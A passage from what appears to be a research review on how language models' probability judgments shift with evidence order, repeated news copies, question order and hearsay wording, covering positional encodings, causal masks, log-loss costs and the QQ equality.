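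The other two Ibis0 versions were better calibrated. Their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 7 for the classifier. The untrained models mostly gave probabilities that were too low. Telling them to start from 50% slightly improved their calibration but made them worse at separating true claims from false ones. When Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it stayed calibrated but lost its ability to rank claims.

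They also checked whether the models' estimates moved by the right amount. A shift of 10 dB is justified if it matches a tenfold increase in the claim's true odds. All the models tended to overreact. In Qwen3 without reasoning, the outcomes justified only about 13% of the average movement. The figure was 41% for the classifier and 89% for Ibis0 without reasoning. However, overreacting equally to all evidence does not cause an order effect.

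### Evidence that arrives over time

Engineers often have to find good settings for something like a battery when each trial is expensive. A *surrogate* is a model that predicts the results of untried settings from the few trials so far, and its uncertainty helps them choose the next trial. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) used language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families as surrogates. They showed the models points from an unknown curve, adding one at a time, and asked for its height elsewhere. The models answered without reasoning first. Lei and Cooper added the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order.

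Lei and Cooper measured confidence by the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its numerical answer, which is not the same as a stated probability. As data points arrived, confidence fell and then recovered. It reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first, and later when they came last. Even after receiving all the points, the models could end in different states depending on the order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical surrogate, always reaches the same final state from the same points in any order.

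Only the difference at the end is clearly an error. A temporary fall in confidence can be reasonable, because a new point may rule out the curve that seemed most likely. The Gaussian process shows no such fall, but when its settings are fixed, its uncertainty depends only on the points' input positions, not on how surprising their values are.

Order was one of several choices that changed the surrogate. Given the same points, a model predicted less accurately when it was told the wrong type of curve. When Lei and Cooper asked for all the heights in one answer, the curves were more coherent but fitted the known points less well than when they asked for each height separately. Such differences changed which settings the search tried next.

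In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied order effects in a simulated medical case. A child develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection, and the specialists disagree about whether infection can cause them. Language models played a paediatrician, a neurologist, a rheumatologist and a psychiatrist, who wrote in a shared medical record over 16 appointments. Moore and colleagues ran the case three times for each of six specialist orders and scored the paediatrician's belief in the infection theory from 0 to 10.

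The rheumatologist, who was initially open to the theory, influenced the paediatrician most when seen early (*p* < 0.05). Leaving out the rheumatologist kept the paediatrician's belief low (*p* < 0.05). The rheumatologist's belief was higher after a visit to the sceptical neurologist than after one to the psychiatrist (*p* < 0.0001).

Changing the order also changed the evidence, so the influence of the early rheumatologist, which looks like primacy, may have another cause. A laboratory result enters the record only after a doctor requests the test, and each doctor writes new notes after reading the earlier ones. With 18 runs of a single story, the experiment shows that a group of agents can reach different conclusions by different routes, but it can't show how much a model's judgment of a fixed record depends on order.

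### The same story from several outlets

Repeating a piece of evidence should affect a probability judgment almost as little as moving it. If three newspapers print the same agency report, the second and third copies add hardly any evidence. Such copying is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019.

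They then showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share of 80 claims that each model accepted after reading one report, three identical copies from different invented outlets, or three differently worded reports. In the last column, the three copies came with a note that they were reprints of one story.

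| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies had a large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, two small open models. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and it rejected all the claims when told that the copies had one source. It did accept claims when the copies were worded differently, although a reworded story is not independent evidence. Llama 3.2 seemed to respond to the number of outlets rather than the number of copies, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

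The models answered only true or false, so it is unknown how much the probability they assigned to each claim changed. A modest rise in probability could switch many answers from false to true. Some rise is also defensible, since an editor who reprints a story presumably finds it credible.

Shao and colleagues compare the weight models give to agreeing reports from one source with the weight those reports should get. In their cases, each report is correct 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports should count as three if their errors are independent and as one if the reports always agree. At the two levels of dependence in between, the correct weights are 1.70 and 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both to within 0.002. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. When the reports were fully dependent, it counted three as 2.91 reports. Starting from 50%,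 one report justifies a probability of 65%, but a weight of 2.91 leads to 86%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, so its answers stayed too close to the starting probability.

The prompt specified which reports shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other. The results therefore show that the best models can discount repeated evidence when given this information, but not that they would recognise it in a collection of news reports. Telling a model to count each source only once can also make its judgments worse. That instruction helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent, but it raised the expected Brier scores of Opus and Sol by 0.044 when the reports' errors were independent, because it made them ignore useful evidence.

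The effect of plain repetition also varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that models in a simulated social network tended to rate statements as truer if they had seen them before, but that GPT-5-nano did not.

### Comparison with the predictions for people

Hogarth and Einhorn's theory of belief adjustment predicts whether people show primacy or recency based on the response mode, the length of the series, the complexity of the items and whether the items conflict. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) reports an experiment similar to the classic one on first impressions. Several models read a list of each candidate's good and bad traits, then rated the candidate from 1 to 5. When two candidates with the same traits got different ratings, the models preferred the one whose bad traits came first, which is a recency effect, whereas people in this situation show primacy.

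| Study | Evidence and response | Prediction for people | Result for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | One supporting result among nine neutral ones, one answer | Primacy for simple items, no order effect for complex ones | Primacy in four models, recency in two, neither in one |
| *On Psychology of AI* | Good and bad traits, one rating | Primacy | Recency |
| Guiomar and colleagues | Mixed results, a choice in each of 2 to 15 rounds | Recency, with a tendency to primacy in long games | Both among weaker models, little of either in the best |
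| Moore and colleagues | Conflicting specialists, repeated scores | Recency | More influence for an early rheumatologist |

The models do not follow the human pattern, and there are reasons not to expect them to. The theory attributes primacy in long series partly to tiredness, which has no obvious counterpart in a model. Response mode also works differently, because a person judging step by step remembers the previous answer and adjusts it, while a model can adjust an earlier answer only if it is in the prompt. If a researcher sends a fresh prompt with one more item each time, the model gives a series of end-of-sequence judgments.

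The effect also differs in size. Suppose the convincing result in EDB-Bio was worth 6 dB. A person who kept 88% of their earlier log-odds at each step would give it 2.4 dB less weight if it came first than it would get on average in the three later positions. That is about nine times the recency effect Igoe and colleagues found in Claude Opus 5.

Several differences in design could explain why some studies find primacy and others recency. Reasoning shifts the balance towards later items by about half a deciban in EDB-Bio, so a study of models that answer immediately should find more primacy. Neutral filler may also have a different effect from opposing evidence. In EDB-Bio, the specific claim comes after the evidence, so a model reads the results before it knows exactly which claim it has to judge, whereas participants in the bead experiment knew the question from the start. *Words Speak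 Louder Than Order* (2026) reports primacy in Google's Gemma 4 across ten test conditions, but the size of the effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the prompt.

The studies in the table can't separate these explanations because their models, tasks and response formats all differ. To test the human predictions properly, researchers would need to give one model the same conflicting evidence in several orders, and have it answer either once at the end or after each item with its earlier answers in view. None of the four studies does this, and none measures how the order effect changes as the series grows. Igoe and colleagues presented their conflicting pairs in both orders, but they averaged the gaps they report over the two. Guiomar and colleagues gave people and models the same game, but each player chose which evidence to collect.

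Evidence from real forecasting questions is even more indirect. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added five fabricated articles per question to the news supplied to three forecasting systems built on two small models. The fabricated articles moved the forecasts by 13 to 22 percentage points more than five balanced articles did. But each one was a new text supporting the false conclusion, so the study did not test how models treat copies of one story.

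Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, both without news and with up to ten news excerpts. The news raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 25 finance questions from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the 25 entertainment questions from 68% to 40%. Karkar and Chopra attribute some of the errors to "recency bias". In one case, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but changed its answer to yes when given headlines from the preceding days about record highs.

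Recency here means giving too much weight to the latest events, wherever they appear in the prompt. Karkar and Chopra did not vary the order of the excerpts, so their results can't show whether position also matters. News articles are also not exchangeable if their order is the only clue to when events happened. A fair test would put a date on every article and then shuffle them, so that the latest news sometimes comes first.

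## Why order matters to a transformer and what it costs

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads its input as a sequence of tokens. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has to put the evidence in some order, even when it has no natural order.

### How position enters the computation

In each layer of a transformer, every token collects information from other tokens through *attention*, which gives more weight to tokens with more relevant content. This step does not depend on the tokens' positions. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that without some signal of position, shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way, so the network could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

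*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes two common ways to make a transformer sensitive to token order. A *positional encoding* adds information about each token's position. A *mask* hides some tokens from others, and the usual *causal mask* limits each token to the text before it. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that masked models can infer the order of their input even without a positional encoding.

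The mask also means that if result A comes before result B, the model's representation of B can depend on A, but its representation of A can't depend on B. The model can combine the two only when it processes text that follows both, such as the question or its own reasoning. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) tested small transformers on undoing a shuffle. They did no better than random guessing with the causal mask, but were almost always right without it.

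These mechanisms favour different ends of the prompt. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the mask favours early tokens, because their influence accumulates from layer to layer, while common encodings weaken the influence of distant tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds that each layer carries a token's existing information forward. The combined effect is often U-shaped, with the beginning and end counting for more than the middle. Order effects could therefore favour either end, which fits the mix of primacy and recency among the models given EDB-Bio.

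### Experiments that change the positions

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested whether position numbers cause order effects by changing them without changing the text. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, sets of 16 observations in 16 different orders and read off the probability of the next observation. They then restarted the position numbers at each observation, so that no observation was numbered earlier or later than another. The variance in the probability between orders fell by a factor of about 21, although the predictions became slightly less accurate. Random position numbers did not reduce the variance.

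Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on simulated coin tosses. Without a positional encoding, order made no difference beyond rounding error. With any of four common encodings, the variance between orders was at least 100 million times larger, though still tiny in absolute terms. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes order sensitivity. But they had designed these networks to ignore order completely without an encoding, whereas removing a chat model's encoding would leave its causal mask in place.

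Amit (2026) separated the two causes in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*. Amit trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 1B to choose among listed actions, then reordered the list and counted how often the choice changed.

| Version of the model | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.30% |
| Options share the same positions | 12.16% |
| Options cannot draw on one another | 3.82% |
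| Both changes | 0.11% |

Giving the options the same position numbers made the model less stable unless the options were also hidden from one another. In this case, the flow of information between options mattered more than their position numbers, but it took both changes to remove nearly all the sensitivity to order.

Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, also found encoding and masking to be the main causes of order sensitivity in three small models that read images as well as text. Numerical precision was a lesser cause, because a computer rounds as it adds, so the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different sum. Answer letters such as A and B explained only part of the problem. One of the models, LLaVA, gave the same answer in every order for 17% of questions when it replied with a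 letter, and for 61% when the researchers removed the letters and scored the text of each answer instead.

The type of item may explain why resetting positions helped in Chlon and colleagues' work but not in Amit's. A coin toss means the same thing regardless of what came before it, but a model may interpret an option differently after reading a competing one. Most real evidence is more like the options, because its interpretation can depend on what came before it.

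### When order carries information

A model that ignored order altogether would understand text poorly. When Chlon and colleagues repeated their position reset on a task in which the first example had a special meaning, the average log loss, a measure of error explained below, rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

A reordering is called *task-preserving* when the items are exchangeable. For tosses of one coin, only the number of heads and the number of tosses matter, so any order gives the same answer. But shuffling the events in a chronology or the steps of an argument can change the right answer.

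Writing a date beside each item makes the order on the page arbitrary. The order of search results is only partly arbitrary, since a search engine usually puts the most relevant first. Chlon and colleagues therefore used limited shuffles for retrieved passages instead of every possible order.

People often open with their strongest point, so giving extra weight to the first item could be a sensible response to ordinary writing. The same weighting is an error in an experiment where the researcher assigns the positions, but the model has that information only if the prompt states that the order is arbitrary.

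### The price of using one order

Chlon and colleagues use *log loss* to measure how much arbitrary order worsens forecasts. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A forecast of 80% has a log loss of 0.22 nats if the event happens and 1.61 nats if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster minimizes expected loss by stating the correct probability.

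Suppose a Bayesian with the same evidence would give a reference probability that doesn't depend on order. The *excess loss* of a forecast is its expected log loss minus that of the reference. Chlon and colleagues prove that:

average excess loss of a single order = excess loss of the order-averaged forecast + order-averaging gain

The order-averaged forecast is the mean of the probabilities from all acceptable orders. The gain from averaging can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The gain is zero only if every order gives the same forecast.

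Take two equally likely orders that lead to forecasts of 0.60 and 0.80, with a reference of 0.70:

| Forecast | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.632 |
| Second order, 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.639 |
| Average, 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |

The forecasts from the two single orders have an average expected loss of 0.636 nats, about 0.025 more than the averaged forecast. Since the averaged forecast equals the reference, the whole excess comes from order.

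Averaging beats a typical order but not necessarily the best one. If the reference were 0.80 instead, the second order would be exactly right, and the averaged forecast would be worse than it by 0.026 nats. Choosing between the two orders at random would be worse than the second order by 0.046 nats on average.

The gain is roughly the variance of the forecasts divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their average. Forecasts of 45% and 55% around a reference of 50% add only 0.005 nats to the log loss. The same 20-point gap as in the table adds about 0.10 nats if the forecasts are 79% and 99% and the reference is 89%, because log loss rises steeply for confident mistakes. A 20-point gap adds 0.01 to the Brier score anywhere on the scale.

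Chlon and colleagues measured the gain on 3,059 questions from five factuality benchmarks, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 0.104 nats per token and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.0098, a tenfold difference between two models of similar size and age. On a yes-or-no question with a reference of 50%, Qwen's gain corresponds to two orders that give 28% and 72%, and Llama's to two that give 43% and 57%. The spread between orders also grew with the number of passages, more steeply for Qwen than for Llama.

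Order mattered less on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where Chlon and colleagues shuffled the eight worked examples before each question. Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders lowered its log loss by only 0.0023 nats. The probability that the model assigned to the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders. The averaged forecast was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those the model was wrong in every order tested.

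### Whether a model that depends on order can be Bayesian

Many researchers have suggested that a language model reading examples in its prompt behaves roughly like a Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this idea and rejected it. They imagine a company halfway through a trial of a headache drug, with results from 50 of 100 patients. The company has a language model invent results for the other 50 and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue the trial.

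Invented patients contain no new information, so they may move the model's prediction in one run but should leave the average over many runs unchanged. This is the *martingale property*, and every Bayesian's predictions have it when the data are exchangeable. For example, someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees 6 heads in 8 tosses should put the chance of another head at 7/10. If they imagine a head, the estimate rises to 8/11, and if they imagine a tail, it falls to 7/11. They should imagine heads 70% of the time, so the average estimate is still 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7.

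Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data from a known source. The property held over short runs of model-generated data, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer runs, even though the models had received no new outside information.

A forecaster can pass the martingale test and still be sensitive to order. Suppose its new estimate is always 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. From 0.70, a head leads to 0.73 and a tail to 0.63, and these average 0.70 when weighted by their forecast probabilities of 70% and 30%. The forecaster passes, but it always gives the latest toss more weight than any earlier one. To detect this, a researcher has to test exchangeability directly by shuffling the observations. This test is decisive because the statistician Bruno de Finetti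 showed that, under mild conditions, a forecaster treats every order alike exactly when its predictions match those of a Bayesian who regards the observations as independent draws from one unknown source.

Chlon and colleagues accept that models fail these tests and so are not exact Bayesians. But they argue that a forecaster is scored on the order it actually saw, and that a model can score almost as well as a Bayesian without treating all orders alike. After 256 binary observations, the excess loss relative to the Bayesian forecast was 0.014 nats for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.008 for Qwen2.5-14B. Averaging over orders reduced the excess to less than 0.002 nats for both models, which suggests that most of it came from order.

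They also checked whether the models were simply repeating the observed frequencies. After one head in one toss, that method gives heads a probability of 100%, while a Bayesian estimate is lower. With few observations, the models were clearly closer to the Bayesian estimate. By 256 observations, the two methods give nearly the same answer, so the comparison can't show which one the models are following.

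The reply is convincing for someone who scores thousands of forecasts by log loss, but much less so for a user who sees one number from one order. A model that gives 45% in one order and 55% in another can be within 0.005 nats of a perfect Bayesian, closer than Qwen2.5-7B was in the test above. But if the user acts whenever the probability exceeds 50%, the arbitrary order determines whether they act. They also can't tell whether their order was a good one. In the small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained, the order-averaged forecasts had an excess loss of at most 0.0022 bits per token (a bit is 0.69 nats), but the worst order they sampled had an excess loss of between 0.0049 and 0.0098. For most real forecasts, nobody knows the Bayesian answer, so nobody can check how close the model came.

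### How much of its earlier belief a model keeps

Log loss puts a price on order effects but doesn't predict their direction. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law that does:

final log-odds = (1 + *a*) × prior log-odds + evidence term

The factor 1 + *a* is the prior weight, as in the weighted Bayesian model of human judgment. A Bayesian has *a* = 0.

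Kawada and Kellis estimated the prior weight with arithmetic problems. For example, they might ask a model for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and add that a calculator showed 137. The log-odds compare the probability of the proposed answer with that of the correct one. They tried many wrong answers, some more plausible to the model than others, to see how much of the original difference in plausibility remained. The prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In every model, it was lower when the answer came from a software tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from the user (0.30 to 0.85).

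A prior weight below 1 implies recency, as it did for people, because the second message discounts the first along with the prior. Here is what the law predicts for a model that starts at 50% and receives one message worth +6 dB and one worth −6 dB:

| Prior weight | +6 dB first | −6 dB first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 75% |

Kawada and Kellis showed nine models two messages in both orders. The later message counted for more in every model, but by less than the law predicts. The earlier message had between 56% and 92% of the weight of the later one, whereas the prior weights measured on the same problems implied between 9% and 53%. A model's prior weight was also a poor guide to the size of its order effect. The three Llama models showed the most recency, although the law predicts the least for them because they kept the most of their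 prior. Qwen3-32B kept the least of its prior and was among the models with the weakest recency.

Repetition is another exception. Under the law, a second copy of a message counts like any other new message, but exact repeats of a tool's output had little effect on the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight copies moved the log-odds no further than one copy did.

These results may not apply to stated probabilities. Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of the tokens in a candidate answer, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Their messages also proposed an answer outright, which is a much stronger influence than most evidence. A single message typically moved the log-odds of the proposed answer by 7 to 36 nats, and even 7 nats multiplies the odds by more than 1,000.

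The same evidence can also affect token probabilities and stated estimates differently. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed open models a series of coin tosses, then either measured the probability of heads as the next token or asked how many heads to expect in 100 more tosses. An ideal answer would rise almost one for one with the share of heads in a long record. Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probability rose by 0.74 for each unit of that share after 64 tosses, but the stated estimates of the three smallest models rose by only 0.02 to 0.32. When the prompt instead stated the chance of heads, Llama's next-token probability barely responded, while those three models' stated estimates followed the figure much more closely.

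They also measured how firmly the models held their beliefs, by adding 16 new tosses and checking how far the answers moved. For a Bayesian, a record of 64 tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones. Across nine models it counted for only 20 to 53, so the older tosses had less weight than the new ones. This looks like a recency effect, but the new tosses were also on a separate line with their own label, which may have given them extra weight. When the prompt gave only the totals for the same 64 tosses, they counted for 9 to 151 new ones. The discrepancy largely disappeared when the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step. The 64 tosses then counted for 58 to 67 new ones, whether the prompt had listed or summarised them.

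## Question order, wording and answer format

When a user asks a model for several probabilities, each answer usually stays in the conversation while the model produces the next. The order of the questions carries no information about the world, so it should not affect the answers.

### Asking for likelihoods first or last

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior, the probability before the evidence, and the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis. Together they determine the posterior, the probability after the evidence. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, for all these numbers in two orders. They used problems that psychologists had earlier given to people.

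In one problem, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor. The prompt then said that one of them, for example the woman, had recently performed surgery, and the model estimated the probability that she was the doctor. The model also estimated what percentage of female doctors and of female nurses perform surgery. This likelihood question came first in half of the sessions and last in the other half. The other problem involved a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control. The table shows the median answers.

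| Problem and respondent | Prior, likelihoods last | Prior, likelihoods first | Posterior, likelihoods last | Posterior, likelihoods first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, people | 70% | 75% | 99% | 84% |
| Hospital, GPT-4o | 73% | 70% | 99% | 95% |
| Hospital, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 71% | 95% | 100% |
| Airline, people | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Airline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 95% | 100% |

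All eight of the models' shifts were statistically significant, although Vitali and Banaji did not correct for the number of tests. Asking for likelihoods first lowered GPT-4o's posterior in the hospital problem but raised it in the airline problem. Claude's prior in the hospital problem rose from 50% to 71%, or 3.9 dB, before the model had any information about who had performed surgery.

In the hospital problem, people's median posterior moved by 15 points, more than either model's. But Vitali and Banaji report a larger order effect for the models, because their statistic measures how little the two groups of answers overlap rather than how far apart they are. Claude's answers varied so little within each group that a 5-point shift separated the groups almost completely.

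Some of this could be a benefit of writing down intermediate results. In at least 99% of hospital sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which means that anyone who performs surgery must be the doctor and the posterior has to be 100%. When Claude gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it gave them last, it typically answered 95% and then contradicted that answer with a likelihood of 0% for nurses. GPT-4o's posteriors in the same problem were further from 100% when it gave the likelihoods first, with a median of 95%.

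### The QQ equality

Question order also affects answers in opinion polls, but the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other unexpectedly stays about the same. In 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. When the Gore question came first, 57% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. The share who gave different answers for the two men was 22.1% in the first order and 22.5% in the second.

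The *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question", states this rule for any two yes-or-no questions A and B:

p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes) = p(B yes, A no) + p(B no, A yes)

The left side is the probability that the two answers differ when A comes first, and the right side is the same probability when B comes first. Ordinary probability theory doesn't require the sides to be equal, because different people answer in each order. The equality comes from a quantum model of human judgment. Kang (2026) recounts in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that earlier researchers found the equality held closely across 72 datasets, mostly national surveys.

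Satisfying the equality doesn't show that a respondent works like a quantum system. Kang proves that a simple habit of repetition also satisfies it. Suppose that a fraction *r* of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as if it had come first. If *a* and *b* are the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first, the answers differ with probability:

(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

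Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds. The share who say yes to B in second place is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, which is closer to *a* than *b* is. With *r* = 0.4, the formula gives second-place figures of 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore, almost exactly what Gallup found. But it also implies that 30% of respondents would give different answers about the two men, well above the observed 22%, because it treats opinions of them as otherwise unrelated. Repetition also predicts larger shifts for pairs of questions whose first-place ratings are further apart, but the survey data show almost no such pattern.

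Kang tested whether Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, satisfies the equality. The test had 18 pairs of questions: ten from old polls, versions of three of those with the names changed, and five new ones. Kang read the probabilities of the two permitted answer tokens for the first question, then inserted each possible answer into the conversation and read the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the two gives the probability of each pair of answers without sampling noise. Kang counted the two sides as equal if they differed by no more than 0.02.

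Five pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it, but we can learn little from either result about how the model answers, because the test is informative only when the disagreement rate has room to change. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put more than 99% of its probability on one answer at most of the points where Kang measured it. Probabilities that extreme can satisfy the equality trivially. If the probability of yes is 99.9% for A and 99.8% for B in either order, the answers differ at most 0.3% of the time, so the two sides can't be more than 0.003 apart.

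Certainty can also produce the largest possible violation of the equality. If one near-certain answer flips when the order changes, the two answers go from always agreeing to always disagreeing. This happened with one pair of questions when Kang told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. The pair had satisfied the equality without that instruction. Kang added the instruction to get more varied answers, but seven of the eight pairs tested this way stayed close to certainty.

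A model can even satisfy the equality while its answers depend heavily on order. For one pair, the probabilities were:

| Order | Both yes | Answers differ | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 38.7% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| B first | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The two questions always get the same answer as each other in either order, so the equality holds exactly, even though the probability of yes falls by 39 points for both questions when B comes first. A user who wants to know whether question order matters should therefore compare the probabilities directly, as Vitali and Banaji did. The equality is more useful for deciding between theories of why order matters, but that requires varied answers. A poll gets them by asking many different people, and repeated runs of one model don't represent such a population.

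### The same sentence as fact or as hearsay

Rewording a prompt may change the information it gives, a problem that doesn't arise when exchangeable evidence is reordered. Jhang's comparison of "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that" is a borderline case.

Jhang took 240 pairs of a scene and a claim from a collection based on image captions. Each pair came with one sentence that makes the claim more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water festival nearby would make that less likely. The model gave a probability without either sentence and, in separate conversations, with each one. Jhang then calculated how far the answer moved in the expected direction, averaged over the two sentences. The study covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Two small models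 received all 240 pairs, and the other 13 configurations received 120.

All 15 moved in the expected direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points when the sentence was something "you learned". The hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations and made no reliable difference in the other two. For seven configurations, Jhang also reports how often the answer moved the wrong way:

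| Model | Movement, "learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Wrong way, "learned" | Wrong way, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 22.5 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
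| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

Updates in the wrong direction became more common in all seven, by 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points. More reasoning effort did not change the average effect of hearsay on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The smaller movement is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence. Suppose a fact holds in 40% of cases where the claim is true and 5% of cases where it is false. Learning the fact gives a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises a probability of 50% to 89%. Now suppose the fact comes from someone who would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The probability of hearing the assertion is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42 if the claim is true, and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to 3, and the probability rises only to 75%. By this standard, a model that treats hearsay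 like established fact may be making a mistake. In gpt-oss-120b, hearsay reduced the movement by only 0.9 points.

The wrong-way updates are harder to justify. If a speaker is more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false, as in the example, hearing the assertion should raise the claim's probability. Doubt about such a speaker can shrink the update to zero but can't reverse it. A reversal makes sense only if the words "someone said" are evidence that the statement is false. Jhang points out that they sometimes are, since people who go out of their way to attribute a statement to someone else may not believe it themselves.

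Noise could account for part of the rise. Jhang asked for the starting and updated probabilities in separate conversations, and when Qwen3-8B received the same prompt twice, its answers differed by an average of 9.6 points. If hearsay makes the real update smaller, random variation will more often put the answer on the wrong side of its starting point. Even in the "learned" version, between 45% and 77% of wrong-way updates were no larger than 10 points, depending on the configuration. Noise is a weaker explanation for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was much more consistent between runs but had the second-largest rise.

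Some reversals are also partly reasonable. One scene shows two college football players in a game, and the extra sentence states that the players are all ten years old. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite started at 95% and dropped to 0% when it "learned" this, but answered 99% when "someone said" it. Ten-year-olds don't play college football, so a reader could reasonably dismiss the rumour and stay near 95%. A version of Gemma 4 went from 80% to 0% in the first case and to 100% in the second, but dismissing the rumour doesn't justify a 20-point rise.

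Uniform discounting doesn't describe the results well either. Presenting the supporting sentences to OLMo-2 as hearsay reduced their average effect from 14.4 to 4.7 points, while the opposing sentences kept their full effect of about 26 points. GPT-6.1 Sol showed nearly the reverse, with a small reduction for supporting sentences and a fall from 24.7 to 16.5 points for opposing ones. Jhang noticed these patterns only after seeing the results, so they need a new test.

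Nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so the right amount of discounting is unknown. "You learned" also implies that the sentence is true. The study therefore shows that models respond to the difference between these two phrases, and that the response is usually small compared with the update. In the seven configurations in the table, it is 5% to 25% of the update.

Two versions of a question differ only in framing if a reader can work out each from the other. A reader told that "80% of patients recover" can calculate that 20% don't, and vice versa. The two versions contain the same information, so any difference in the answer is an error. But a reader can't deduce "it rained" from "someone said that it rained". The answers to those two versions may reasonably differ, and a researcher who wants to call the difference an error needs a standard for how large it should be.

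Real speakers complicate this test because they choose their words. A doctor who mentions the 20% who don't recover may be hinting at something about the patient. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording, so it carries no such hint.

### The same probability as a gain or a loss

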